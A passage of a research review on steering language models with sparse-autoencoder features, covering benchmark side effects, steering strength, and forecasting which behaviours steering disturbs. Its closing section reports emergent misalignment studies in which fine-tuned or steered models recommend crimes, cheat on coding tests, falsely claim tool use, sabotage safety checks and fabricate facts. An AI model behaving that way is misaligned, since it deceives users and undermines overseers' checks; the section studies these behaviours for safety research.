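The study used only the tool's default strength. A weaker setting might have done less damage, and the larger model's performance may have dropped less only because its default was weaker. The choice of features could also matter. In a smaller, earlier trial of Auto Steer, a language model picked three features from a shortlist of ten. On the 70B model, these steered more strongly and more coherently than the features Auto Steer chose.

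### Three kinds of specificity

"The rest of the model keeps working" can mean several things, and a test of one says little about the others. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the word specificity for how far steering changes only what it is meant to change, and divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities, such as school maths.
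- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviours closely related to the target. A model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
- Robustness specificity means that those related behaviours also survive a change of circumstances, such as a prompt written to defeat them.

By these standards, the Phi-3 refusal feature failed on the first kind, because steering with it lowered scores on MMLU and GSM8K. It also failed on the second, because the closely related behaviour is answering harmless requests, and the steered model did that less often. The long conversations test whether the intended effect, refusing harmful requests, survives an attack. Goyal and Daumé treat that as a separate question from whether related behaviours survive, so the conversations do not test the third kind.

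They compared five steering methods but left out SAE steering because earlier comparisons had found it weaker than other methods and sometimes damaging to the model's abilities. Their results are therefore not direct evidence about SAE features, but they do show that steering does not always damage general abilities. Across four models of up to 8 billion parameters, only one method significantly reduced MMLU or GSM8K accuracy, and only on one model. However, steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests made them more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, even when they still refused ordinary harmful requests and kept their general abilities.

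### Damage that fluent text and averages hide

Steering Phi-3 Mini with the philosophy feature often produced well-formed paragraphs with false or useless content, which is harder to notice than incoherence. When O'Brien and colleagues asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the model replied that the artist and philosopher Alan Turing had created them. Turing died about 30 years before the characters were created. Asked about cancelling a mobile subscription, the model discussed Immanuel Kant and the self that lies beyond the empirical world. It still correctly answered that the United Nations Headquarters is in New York. Someone who checked only a few easy questions, or read for style, could miss these failures.

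Sprejer and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.30 between coherence and accuracy over all answers, for both models. Answers rated near 1 for coherence were right 30% to 35% of the time, and answers rated 5 were right 70% to 90% of the time. They describe incoherence as a direct predictor of lost reasoning ability, which is too strong, because coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether an answer is right. A coherence check would therefore miss many wrong answers.

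An average score can also hide damage, because answers that improve offset answers that get worse. *CorrSteer* measures this with the side effect ratio, the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. When its method steered Gemma-2-2B with one feature per layer, MMLU accuracy rose from 52.2% to 55.5%, with 697 wrong answers becoming right and 182 right answers becoming wrong, for a ratio of 0.21. Fine-tuning reached almost the same accuracy, 55.8%, but it corrected 1,616 answers and made 1,108 right answers wrong, six times as many as steering, for a ratio of 0.41. On XSTest, accuracy stayed within a point of its starting value while about 16 answers got better and 17 got worse.

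The choice of test can also hide damage. *CorrSteer* varies the steering strength of features chosen to increase refusals. A strength of 1, the method's usual setting, corresponds to the mean activation on successful samples.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
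| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

Up to a strength of 1.5, MMLU accuracy changed by less than a point, while refusals of harmless requests became about 15 times as common. Someone looking only at MMLU would think the steering did almost no harm. At a strength of 2, the model broke down and refused hardly anything, yet its MMLU score was still only about two points below normal.

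MMLU is a mild test of steering because the model answers with a single letter, so errors can't build up as they can over the many steered tokens of a worked GSM8K solution. When *CorrSteer* selected one feature per layer specifically for GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points across runs.

In one Phi-3 experiment, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the refusal feature's existing value by a fixed factor instead of clamping it. At a factor of 1,000, MMLU accuracy fell to 0.26%, while TruthfulQA accuracy was 62.6%, close to the unsteered 65.0%. Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so the model had almost certainly stopped answering in the required form. The TruthfulQA questions asked only for "True" or "False", and a model that always gives the same answer can still score around half. No single benchmark can therefore reliably detect the damage from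 steering, and a short-answer test can miss it entirely.

### Lower strength

Defenders of steering reply that these losses come from careless use, and that experimenters can avoid most of them by pushing less, pushing in fewer places, or pushing only when the situation calls for it. The first suggestion has the most evidence behind it. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their search on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found two refusal features and swept the clamp value for each. These are the results for the better one, with refusals measured on Wild Guard:

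| Clamp value | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 60.3% | 7.1% |
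| 4 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 53.5% | 0.4% |

With the clamp at 1.5, the model's refusal rate rose 13 points on harmful requests and 4 points on harmless ones, and its MMLU score fell about 2 points. Doubling the clamp to 3 raised refusals of harmful requests by only another 9 points, while MMLU fell another 12 and the model lost nearly all of its ability to do school maths. The intended effect rises quickly and then levels off, while the damage grows slowly at first and then faster, so a moderate setting can get over half of the benefit with a small part of the damage.

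The safe range of steering strengths is hard to guess in advance. GSM8K accuracy was above its unsteered level at a strength of 1.5 and close to zero at 3. These values don't carry over to Phi-3 Mini, where clamping usually began to change the text only above 10. Lowering the strength helps less when the behaviour is far from what the model would normally do, such as using humour in an exam answer, than when it builds on a habit from training, such as refusal.

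### Steering fewer tokens

Many experiments steer every token, including the user's question. *CorrSteer* starts steering at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first word of its reply. Its side effects were fairly small, but it does not compare this approach with steering the whole prompt, so the small side effects could instead be due to the features or the modest steering strengths.

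*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares steering only the prompt's last token with steering every token, but it doesn't compare steering response tokens with steering every token. With steering on only the prompt's last token, the paper's method scored about as well on MMLU as the rival method. With steering on every token, the best rival settings collapsed on MMLU and produced fragments of web addresses, while the paper's method had only small side effects. Steering every token is therefore riskier, but it doesn't always cause severe damage.

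Leaving the prompt unsteered does not prevent damage from building up as the model answers. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) combined several SAE features into a direction against toxic language and applied it to Gemma 2 2B as it answered ordinary instructions. Steering every generated token, but not the prompt, raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2 and increased repetition. Two judge models usually preferred the unsteered answers.

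### Steering only when a condition holds

O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini only on prompts that a separate model classified as unsafe, clamping the refusal feature to 12. The model refused 85.9% of harmful Wild Guard requests, compared with 96.0% when they steered every prompt and 58.3% with no steering. It refused 9.1% of harmless requests and scored 66.2% on MMLU, compared with 68.4% and 36.0% when they steered every prompt. Its GSM8K accuracy was 84.7%, slightly above the unsteered score.

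This is a large improvement, but most of it comes from the classifier. The feature does as much damage as before on the prompts where it is active, but the damage matters less there because a refusal needs no arithmetic. A system with a good classifier could also refuse every flagged prompt without steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using steering for borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure, but they did not test this. The classifier comes from the makers of Wild Guard, so it may do worse on other kinds of requests.

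The feature's own activity was a poor criterion for when to steer. Multiplying its existing value, as in the experiment with the factor of 1,000, reduced MMLU accuracy to 43.7% at a factor of 250. Multiplication should have no effect where the feature is inactive, so the feature must have been slightly active on ordinary exam questions, and a large enough multiplier turned that slight activity into strong steering.

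Eshraghi and colleagues decided token by token whether to steer, based on how far the residual vector already pointed in the desired direction. One version steers the tokens furthest from the target. Another also keeps a running record, so it steers more when the text has been off target for a while. The researchers compared both versions with steering the same share of tokens chosen at random.

With about half the tokens steered, the version with the running record had a perplexity of 23.9, almost the same as the unsteered model's 23.0. Steering a random half gave 30.2. Steering fewer tokens avoided over half of the loss of fluency, and choosing them well avoided nearly all of the rest. In separate experiments on making text fearful or sad, at a moderate budget, the same method kept 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token. The fluency figures come from the toxicity direction, so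 the two results describe different answers. Neither tested knowledge or maths.

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) tests a method that adjusts the strength of steering to the model's current state, though the method does not use SAE features. On MMLU and three other tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with constant strength and 68.1% with adjustable strength. The adjustment recovered about 70% of the loss. The gap between the two methods was wider when steering combined two attributes, with averages of 63.9% for adjustable strength and 41.6% for constant strength.

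## Whether side effects can be forecast before steering

Researchers usually discover the side effects of steering by testing the model after they steer it, so they find only the damage their tests cover. A forecast made beforehand could rule out bad features with little compute, and might point to damage nobody had thought to test for. Most attempts to forecast side effects start from the overlap between SAE features.

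### How a push reaches other features

Decoder directions overlap, so steering along one also changes the residual vector's components along its neighbours. If a neighbour's direction has cosine c with the steered one, a push of length α changes the component along that neighbour by αc.

In the worked example with a residual vector of length 100, clamping a feature to 10 times its maximum added 50 units. This also raises the vector's projection onto a neighbouring feature's direction by 50 × 0.3, or 15, if the cosine between the two directions is 0.3. If the neighbour's maximum activation is also 5, that increase is three times its maximum. The neighbour's activation need not rise by 15, because the encoder computes it separately.

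Feature directions often overlap. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues measured the overlap between features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary of about 16,000 features. A feature's average cosine was 0.39 with its closest neighbour and 0.19 with its 50 closest. A push of 50 along one feature would therefore change the reading along its closest neighbour by about 20, and along its 50 closest by about 10 on average. Two random directions in the model's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which would give a change of about 1. In a dictionary four times as large, the averages rose to 0.55 and 0.32, so splitting the model's activity into finer features makes steering one feature affect its neighbours more.

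These figures describe only the layer where the push happens. The later layers then process the changed vector, and side effects on the text depend on what they do with it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, by Evan Duan, gives a formula for a small push. Let φⱼ(h) be the activation of feature j in a later layer, written as a function of the residual vector h at the steered layer, and let d be the steered feature's decoder direction. Then the change in the later feature is roughly:

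Δuⱼ ≈ α ∇φⱼ(h) · d

The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) gives the rate at which the later feature's activation would change with each number in h. The later feature's activation changes a lot if the steered direction lines up with this gradient, regardless of the cosine between the two decoder directions. Guo, Li and Chen used the same kind of approximation to predict how steering changes the probability of an answer.

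The formula fails when a push is large enough to switch a feature on, because an inactive feature has a gradient of zero and the formula predicts no change for a push of any size. Cosine similarity can also miss effects. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that it measures whether two features write in similar directions, not whether one changes the other, and that two features can jointly activate a later one even if each has a low cosine with it. For example, if the later feature stays at zero until its reading passes 10, and each of two pushes raises the reading by 6, only the two pushes together switch it on.

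### Building a vector with fewer side effects

One way around these problems is to steer with a large number of vectors, record what happens, and use the records to forecast the effects of a new vector. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, call their version SAE-Targeted Steering. They measured the effects of a vector in Gemma-2-2B as follows:

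1. Add the vector at layer 12 and have the model write 896 texts of 32 tokens each.
2. Pass the texts back through the model up to layer 12 and average each SAE feature's activation over all tokens.
3. Subtract the same averages for texts from the unsteered model.

This gives one number for each of the SAE's 16,384 features. Together, the numbers describe how the steered text differs from ordinary text.

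The measured effects often differed from what the feature's activations suggested. One feature seemed to fire on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. It fires only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and a year often comes next. Steering with a feature for the word "say" similarly increased a feature for "hello". Chalnev and colleagues picked the month example by hand, but it fits the pattern of the "primary" feature, which made the model write "school". The largest side effect in the month case was a less meaningful change in a feature that is active on 45% of all tokens and has no clear subject.

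They then repeated the measurement for 50,000 steering vectors, taken from a larger SAE at the same layer, and fitted a linear forecast:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, scaled to length one, and ŷ is the forecast change in every feature. The matrix M has one column for each feature, and column Mⱼ is the direction that raises the forecast for feature j fastest. The constant b holds the changes that the fit assigns to every vector, whatever its direction. To steer towards feature j, they use this vector, rescaled to length one:

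s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The first term points towards the target, and the second removes the direction associated with the changes common to all steering.

The formula does not penalise effects on other features, but the way Chalnev and colleagues collected their data does so indirectly. They set the length of each of the 50,000 vectors so that the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.5. Suppose two vectors raise the target feature by 0.1 per unit of length, but one also disturbs many other features. That vector might reach the loss limit at a length of 40, and the cleaner one at 80. Their recorded effects on the target would then be 4 and 8. The fit treats both vectors as having length one, so it favours the cleaner one.

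Another method solves directly for a vector that raises the target feature and leaves every other feature unchanged. It averaged 0.120 in tests, compared with 0.360 for the simpler formula. This may be partly because a vector with 2,304 entries cannot independently control 16,384 features.

The tests covered nine topics, including London, weddings and anger. The model continued the words "I think", and GPT-4o mini rated each text for the topic and for coherence. The score is the product of the two ratings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, at the best steering strength. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, later ran the same kind of test with the published forecasts, and got similar results. These are the averages over the nine topics:

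| Steering vector | Gemma-2-2B, Chalnev and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Soo and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Chalnev and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Soo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE feature | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.218 | 0.227 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.347 |

The targeted vector did better than the feature's own decoder direction in both models, by a factor of almost three in the smaller one. Steering directly with the London feature almost completely failed, scoring 0.006, while the vector aimed at the same feature scored 0.538. So a feature can be a good target for steering even when its own direction works poorly for steering. The targeted vector's advantage over difference-in-means is less certain, because in the larger model difference-in-means did better on four of the nine topics and tied on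 another.

The scores are weaker evidence about side effects. They are based on whether text is on the subject and grammatical, so a change of tone or a loss of knowledge in fluent text does not lower them. Steering with the London vector at a strength of 160 produced text almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London, which the label does not suggest. Part of the gain in coherence may also be an artefact. Steering with only the second term of the formula raised the coherence rating from 0.64 to about 0.72, but at higher strengths nearly every text contained a proper noun, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may have rated such texts higher.

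Soo and colleagues found that every method, including the targeted one, lost accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, at steering strengths above about 50. The London vector worked best at a strength of 100. They did not include it in the MMLU test, but the comparison suggests that a vector chosen to have few side effects can still need a strength that reduces accuracy.

This method forecasts only in a limited sense, because someone has to steer with tens of thousands of vectors before it can predict the effects of a new one. Soo and colleagues add that each layer needs its own data, and that forecasts were publicly available only for layer 12 of the two Gemma models. Comparing decoder directions by cosine similarity would take much less computation, but it seems to be a poor substitute. In an earlier Gemma model, Chalnev and colleagues started from a wedding feature and found 16 related features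 by following similar effects, including "ceremony", "venue" and "bride and groom". Following similar decoder directions turned up only seven, two of which, "parents" and "siblings", were not among the 16. They judged by eye which features belonged, so the counts are rough.

### Screening features without steering

Duan tested whether statistics computed without steering can identify the features that will steer cleanly. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To check the forecasts, Duan steered with every feature, adding its decoder direction once, at the last token of passages from Wikipedia. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some activated it barely or not at all, and some were chosen at random.

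Two measurements describe how clean the steering was. The first is stability, or how consistent a feature's effect is across passages. On each passage, steering changes the scores of all possible next tokens, and these changes form a vector. Stability is the average cosine between these vectors and their mean, so a feature with the same effect on every passage would score 1. The main version ignores the sign of each cosine, so an exactly opposite effect also counts as consistent.

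Collateral spread measures how many other features change when a model is steered. Duan ran an SAE at a later layer and counted the features, out of a fixed set, whose activation changed by more than 0.05. Dividing this count by the length of the vector of changes in token scores gives the collateral per unit of effect. The count includes wanted changes, such as a later coffee feature activating when the model is steered with a coffee feature.

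The forecasts use four kinds of information:

- geometry, including the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors and its crowding, which is its average cosine with its nearest neighbours, ignoring signs
- how often, how strongly and how evenly the feature fires
- which other features fire along with it
- how strongly its direction raises or lowers output tokens according to the logit lens

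All of these can be computed without a steered pass, whereas the output score of Arad and colleagues needs one for each feature. Duan fitted a linear forecast on four-fifths of the features, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every feature had been in the test group. Duan compared the main forecast, which leaves out how strongly a feature fires, with two baselines, one that uses only how often a feature fires and one that uses only how strongly.

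| Model | Gain over firing frequency | Gain over activation strength | Correlation with stability | Correlation with number of features moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | +0.390 | +0.249 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Pythia-70M | +0.421 | +0.299 | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.193 | +0.182 | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.451 | +0.386 | 0.447 | 0.631 |

All the figures are rank correlations or differences between them, and the gains are averages over eight measures of steering. The gains look large partly because the baselines were often near zero, so the correlations themselves are more informative. A correlation of 0.6 can sort a long list of features, but it leaves about two-thirds of the variation in ranking unexplained, so the forecast for any one feature can easily be wrong. The stability column counts opposite effects as inconsistent. When signs are ignored, the correlation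 in Gemma was only 0.028.

The most useful statistic also differed between models. In GPT-2 small, crowding was the best single predictor of how many later features would change, with a correlation of 0.466, as the leakage mechanism suggests. In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor was the size of the effect on output tokens (0.391 and 0.464). In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between stability and the length of the encoder vector. Gemma's directions are also the least crowded of the four, with an average cosine of 0.18 compared with 0.39 in GPT-2, which may leave less leakage for crowding to predict. Duan concludes that the procedure works across models but no single predictor does.

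Duan also ran a more practical test of whether the forecast helps someone choose features. After training the forecast on some features, Duan ranked the others by how cleanly they should steer. Duan then steered on new passages with groups from the top and bottom of the ranking, matched for the size of their expected effect.

| Model | Features per group | Stability, forecast clean | Stability, forecast messy | Collateral per effect, forecast clean | Collateral per effect, forecast messy |
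|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32 | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Screening improved both stability and collateral per effect in GPT-2 small, although the collateral result is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. In Pythia, it improved only stability. The features rated clean under Duan's forecast changed slightly more later-layer features than the others did (25.9 versus 23.3). Their collateral per effect matched the others' only because their effects were larger.

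In Llama, screening reduced collateral by about a quarter, from roughly 3.6 to 2.7 of the 1,024 features that Duan tracked, and made no clear difference to stability. This is the most convincing collateral result because the two groups had effects of almost the same size. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary four times as large, the forecasts still correlated with the measurements, but the reduction in collateral was no longer statistically significant.

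The Gemma result is the weakest. Collateral fell by about 4%, and stability was, if anything, worse in the group that should have been clean. Gemma may have little stability to forecast. Both groups would score below 0.10 if every effect counted with its sign, compared with an average of about 0.06 for unrelated effects if Duan used all 256 new passages for each feature. Hoang and colleagues likewise found that very few features in Gemma-2-2B push the token scores in one consistent direction.

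The main limitation is that these forecasts have been tested only with small pushes. Duan added one unit at one token, which barely changed the probabilities of the next token. Visibly changing what a model writes usually takes a much larger push. In GPT-2 small, the stability advantage held when Duan doubled the push, but the collateral advantage was no longer significant. The effects of a large push on later layers, such as features switching on, may follow different rules.

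### Crowded features need less of a push

Khan and colleagues forecast a different quantity, the steering strength a feature needs. They define this as the smallest coefficient that raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts about unsafe subjects. They tried eight coefficients from 0.25 to 20 for each feature, and classed the feature as out of reach if none was enough. They compared the results with neighbour density, the feature's average cosine similarity with its 50 closest neighbours. Calculating neighbour density requires only the SAE's weights, without running the model.

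| Model and layer | Features out of reach | Correlation between density and strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 12% | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 27% | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | – | −0.125 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 3% | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 46% | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0% | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0% | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 13% | about 0 |

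The correlations exclude features that were out of reach. A negative correlation means that crowded features needed less steering. Khan and colleagues attribute this to leakage into neighbours that also favour refusal, and their data support the explanation. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as those of features that were hard to steer. Liu and colleagues used the same overlap to improve steering by adding a feature's neighbours to the vector.

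The forecast can rank features but cannot predict the coefficient each one needs. A regression on density and the other statistics explained at most 7% of the variation in required strength on features it had not seen, partly because most features needed 2, 3 or 5, which left little variation to explain. The statistics were better at separating easy features from hard ones. Given one of each, they ranked the easy feature first between 61% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

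In one comparison, using the larger Gemma-2-2B dictionary, density correlated more strongly with the strength needed (−0.435) than the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1 did (−0.339). Both correlations are modest, but calculating density, a geometric measure, requires no steering.

The method broke down in the deepest layers. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the text became incoherent across most of the coefficient range. Khan and colleagues attribute this to larger activations, which made the same coefficients steer about 2.5 times as strongly as in layer 22. In layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, almost half the features never reached the threshold. Adjusting the coefficients for each layer might prevent some of these failures.

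In Qwen3-8B, density had no relationship with the strength needed among features that could reach the threshold. With the unreachable features included, the correlation was +0.28, the opposite sign from Gemma, because the features that failed tended to be the crowded ones. Choosing crowded features based on the Gemma results would therefore have picked more of the failures. Khan and colleagues suspect the cause is how the Qwen SAE was trained, which made its decoder directions more uniform, but they did not test this.

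The measurements of refusal are also rough, because they come from a search for phrases such as "I cannot", which caught only 57.5% of the refusals that a separate judge identified. Khan and colleagues argue that the true correlations are therefore probably stronger than those they report. That would follow if the errors were random, but the search agreed with the judge much less often at high coefficients, so the errors may distort the results for features that need strong steering.

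Together with Duan's results, this makes it harder to choose features. Crowded features need a smaller push in Gemma and Llama, but steering them disturbs more of the later features in GPT-2 small and has less stable effects in Pythia. The leakage that makes a feature respond to a small push can also spread the push to unintended concepts.

Crowded features overlap more with their neighbours but may need a smaller push, and these two effects may partly cancel. Suppose a crowded feature has an average cosine of 0.4 with its neighbours and needs a push of 3 to produce the desired effect on the target, while an isolated one has an average cosine of 0.1 and needs a push of 10. The average change along a neighbour's direction is then 1.2 for the crowded feature and 1.0 for the isolated one. At an equal push of 3, the change is four times as large for the crowded feature. The difference in side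 effects therefore depends on whether a researcher compares features at the same strength or at the same effect on the target.

Duan's experiment used the same strength for every feature, and its collateral measure divides by the total change in token scores, which includes unintended changes. Khan and colleagues measured only refusals, but they plan to measure side effects both at the strength each feature needs and at a shared low strength, which would settle the question for refusal. The conflict may also be milder in some models than in others. In Gemma-2-2B, crowding alone correlated only weakly (0.17) with how many later features moved, although Duan worked at layer 12 and Khan and colleagues at layers 20 to 24.

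### Which behaviour will change

A user can't tell what to watch for from a forecast that steering a feature will disturb 15 others. The user may not care if those features concern punctuation, but the same number of disturbed refusal features could be a serious problem. The count also omits the direction of each change.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to forecast which behaviours steering would change, and in which direction. They used difference-in-means vectors, not SAE features, so their results apply only indirectly to SAE steering. They built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 47 and 52 of these vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. A judge model then rated the steered answers from 1 to 4 on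 each of the 67 behaviours, at several steering strengths that kept the text readable.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular vectors rather than from steering in any direction. About 64% of the variation lay along a single axis, from shorter answers to longer, more explanatory ones.

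Cosines between the vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects, even with the best of several adjustments. They cannot do well because the cosine between A and B is the same as the cosine between B and A, so a forecast based on it has to predict that steering towards A affects B the same way that steering towards B affects A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with clear effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

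Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. In a common safety check, a low cosine is taken as a sign that steering is unlikely to affect refusal.

Their own forecast follows the push through the model, much as the first-order formula does. From ordinary, unsteered answers, they fit a linear map W that predicts the residual vector a few layers further on, and a probe rⱼ that reads behaviour j from that later vector. The forecast effect of steering with vector vᵢ on behaviour j is:

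M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Because vᵢ and rⱼ come from different procedures, the forecast effect of A on B can differ from that of B on A. Fitting the forecasts required about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model, compared with about 128,000 steered answers to measure all the side effects directly.

For the 10% of side effects forecast to be largest, the forecast was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecast would help a user decide which behaviours to test, but it cannot replace testing because it gets the direction wrong in at least one case out of five.

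The full ranking of side effects was harder to predict. The rank correlation between forecast and measurement was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosines. These figures cover only the behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The main obstacle seems to have been the probes, because replacing the predicted activations with the actual steered ones improved the forecast only a little. Measurement noise was not the main obstacle, since repeating the measurement on different prompts gave correlations of 0.79 to 0.91.

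How much a behaviour changed depended mostly on the behaviour itself. Ranking behaviours by how much other steering vectors had changed them identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. The similarity between two behaviours' written descriptions was a poor predictor of how much steering one would affect the other, with a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10.

These results depend heavily on the judge model. A second judge closely agreed with the first on the answers both rated, but human raters who did not know how the answers were produced reproduced the first judge's ordering on only four of 15 behaviours. The method needs only a direction and a set of probes, so a researcher could replace vᵢ with an SAE feature's decoder direction to learn which of the 67 behaviours to check before steering with that feature.

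## Steering as a test of why a model behaves as it does

Researchers can use steering to test an explanation of why a model behaves badly or suspiciously well. If a feature drives the behaviour, increasing the feature's activation should produce the behaviour in a model that lacks it, and decreasing the activation should remove the behaviour from a model that has it. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet's secrecy and internal-conflict features on single prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since run the test on many prompts and counted the results.

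### Persona features in GPT-4o

Training a language model further on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this by training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and called it emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

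Bad car advice contains nothing about robbing banks, so the researchers suspected that the training had strengthened something the model already knew. They searched for it in five steps:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which has had no training as an assistant.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and average each feature's activation. One prompt asks what the model would do as ruler of the world.
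3. Rank the features by how much their average rose across nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
4. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these at a strength of 0.4, and keep the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
5. For each of the 40, try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and use the highest one that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten features with the strongest effect.

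Steering strength is measured relative to the typical length of the activation vectors at that layer, so a strength of 0.4 adds a vector about 40% as long as the one it changes. The strength at which the text broke down differed from feature to feature.

Before steering, Wang and colleagues predicted that a feature driving misalignment would increase it in the original GPT-4o when raised and reduce it in the fine-tuned models when lowered. The ten features they selected did both. The increase was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers had picked these features out of 1,000 for raising misalignment. The reduction is a better test, because the selection relied mainly on raising features in the original model. The study shows the size of both effects in graphs, so the clearest numbers come from a later study of open models.

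Nobody could have used the labels to predict the effects of steering, because the researchers wrote them afterward. The strongest feature, "toxic persona", fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. When offered one wish, the model wished for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, but the list also includes "understatement", "scathing review" and "first person narrative", which few people would choose as causes of malice from their labels alone.

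There is good evidence that the toxic persona feature also plays a part in emergent misalignment when models are not being steered. In the main comparison, its activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was wrong, before the model gave any malicious answers in the evaluation. Raising it in the original model made the wrong answers in the training data more probable and almost all the correct ones less probable, so fine-tuning on wrong answers would tend to raise it.

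Other results show that the toxic persona feature is not the whole explanation. Raising it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make the model less accurate, whereas raising the "sarcasm/satire" feature did reduce accuracy. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviours found in any fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on human-written data, including harmless answers, also led to some malicious answers, usually along with incoherent ones. The toxic persona feature was not very active in those models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that this is probably a different effect.

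Training GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests produced a similar mismatch. The resulting model gave no malicious answers on the 44 prompts, but its answers more often included claims to have used tools it did not have. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in one trained not to cheat. Yet raising the feature in the original GPT-4o did not increase such claims, although it did increase sabotage of safety checks and fabrication of facts. A feature labelled "deception" was among those that most increased the claims about tools.

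### The same test on four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar experiment on four open models with public SAEs. They compared each model trained on harmful advice with the same model trained on good advice about the same subject (medicine, law or security), so a feature that rises only because the text is medical cancels out.

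The researchers ranked the features by how much more active they were in the harmful version and read the labels of the top 200 for each subject. They then chose features whose labels suggested jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's rules), deception, manipulation or mockery. Because they chose features by label before steering with them, the experiment tests whether labels can identify causes. Of the 126 features selected, 25 (about one in five) produced misaligned answers with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

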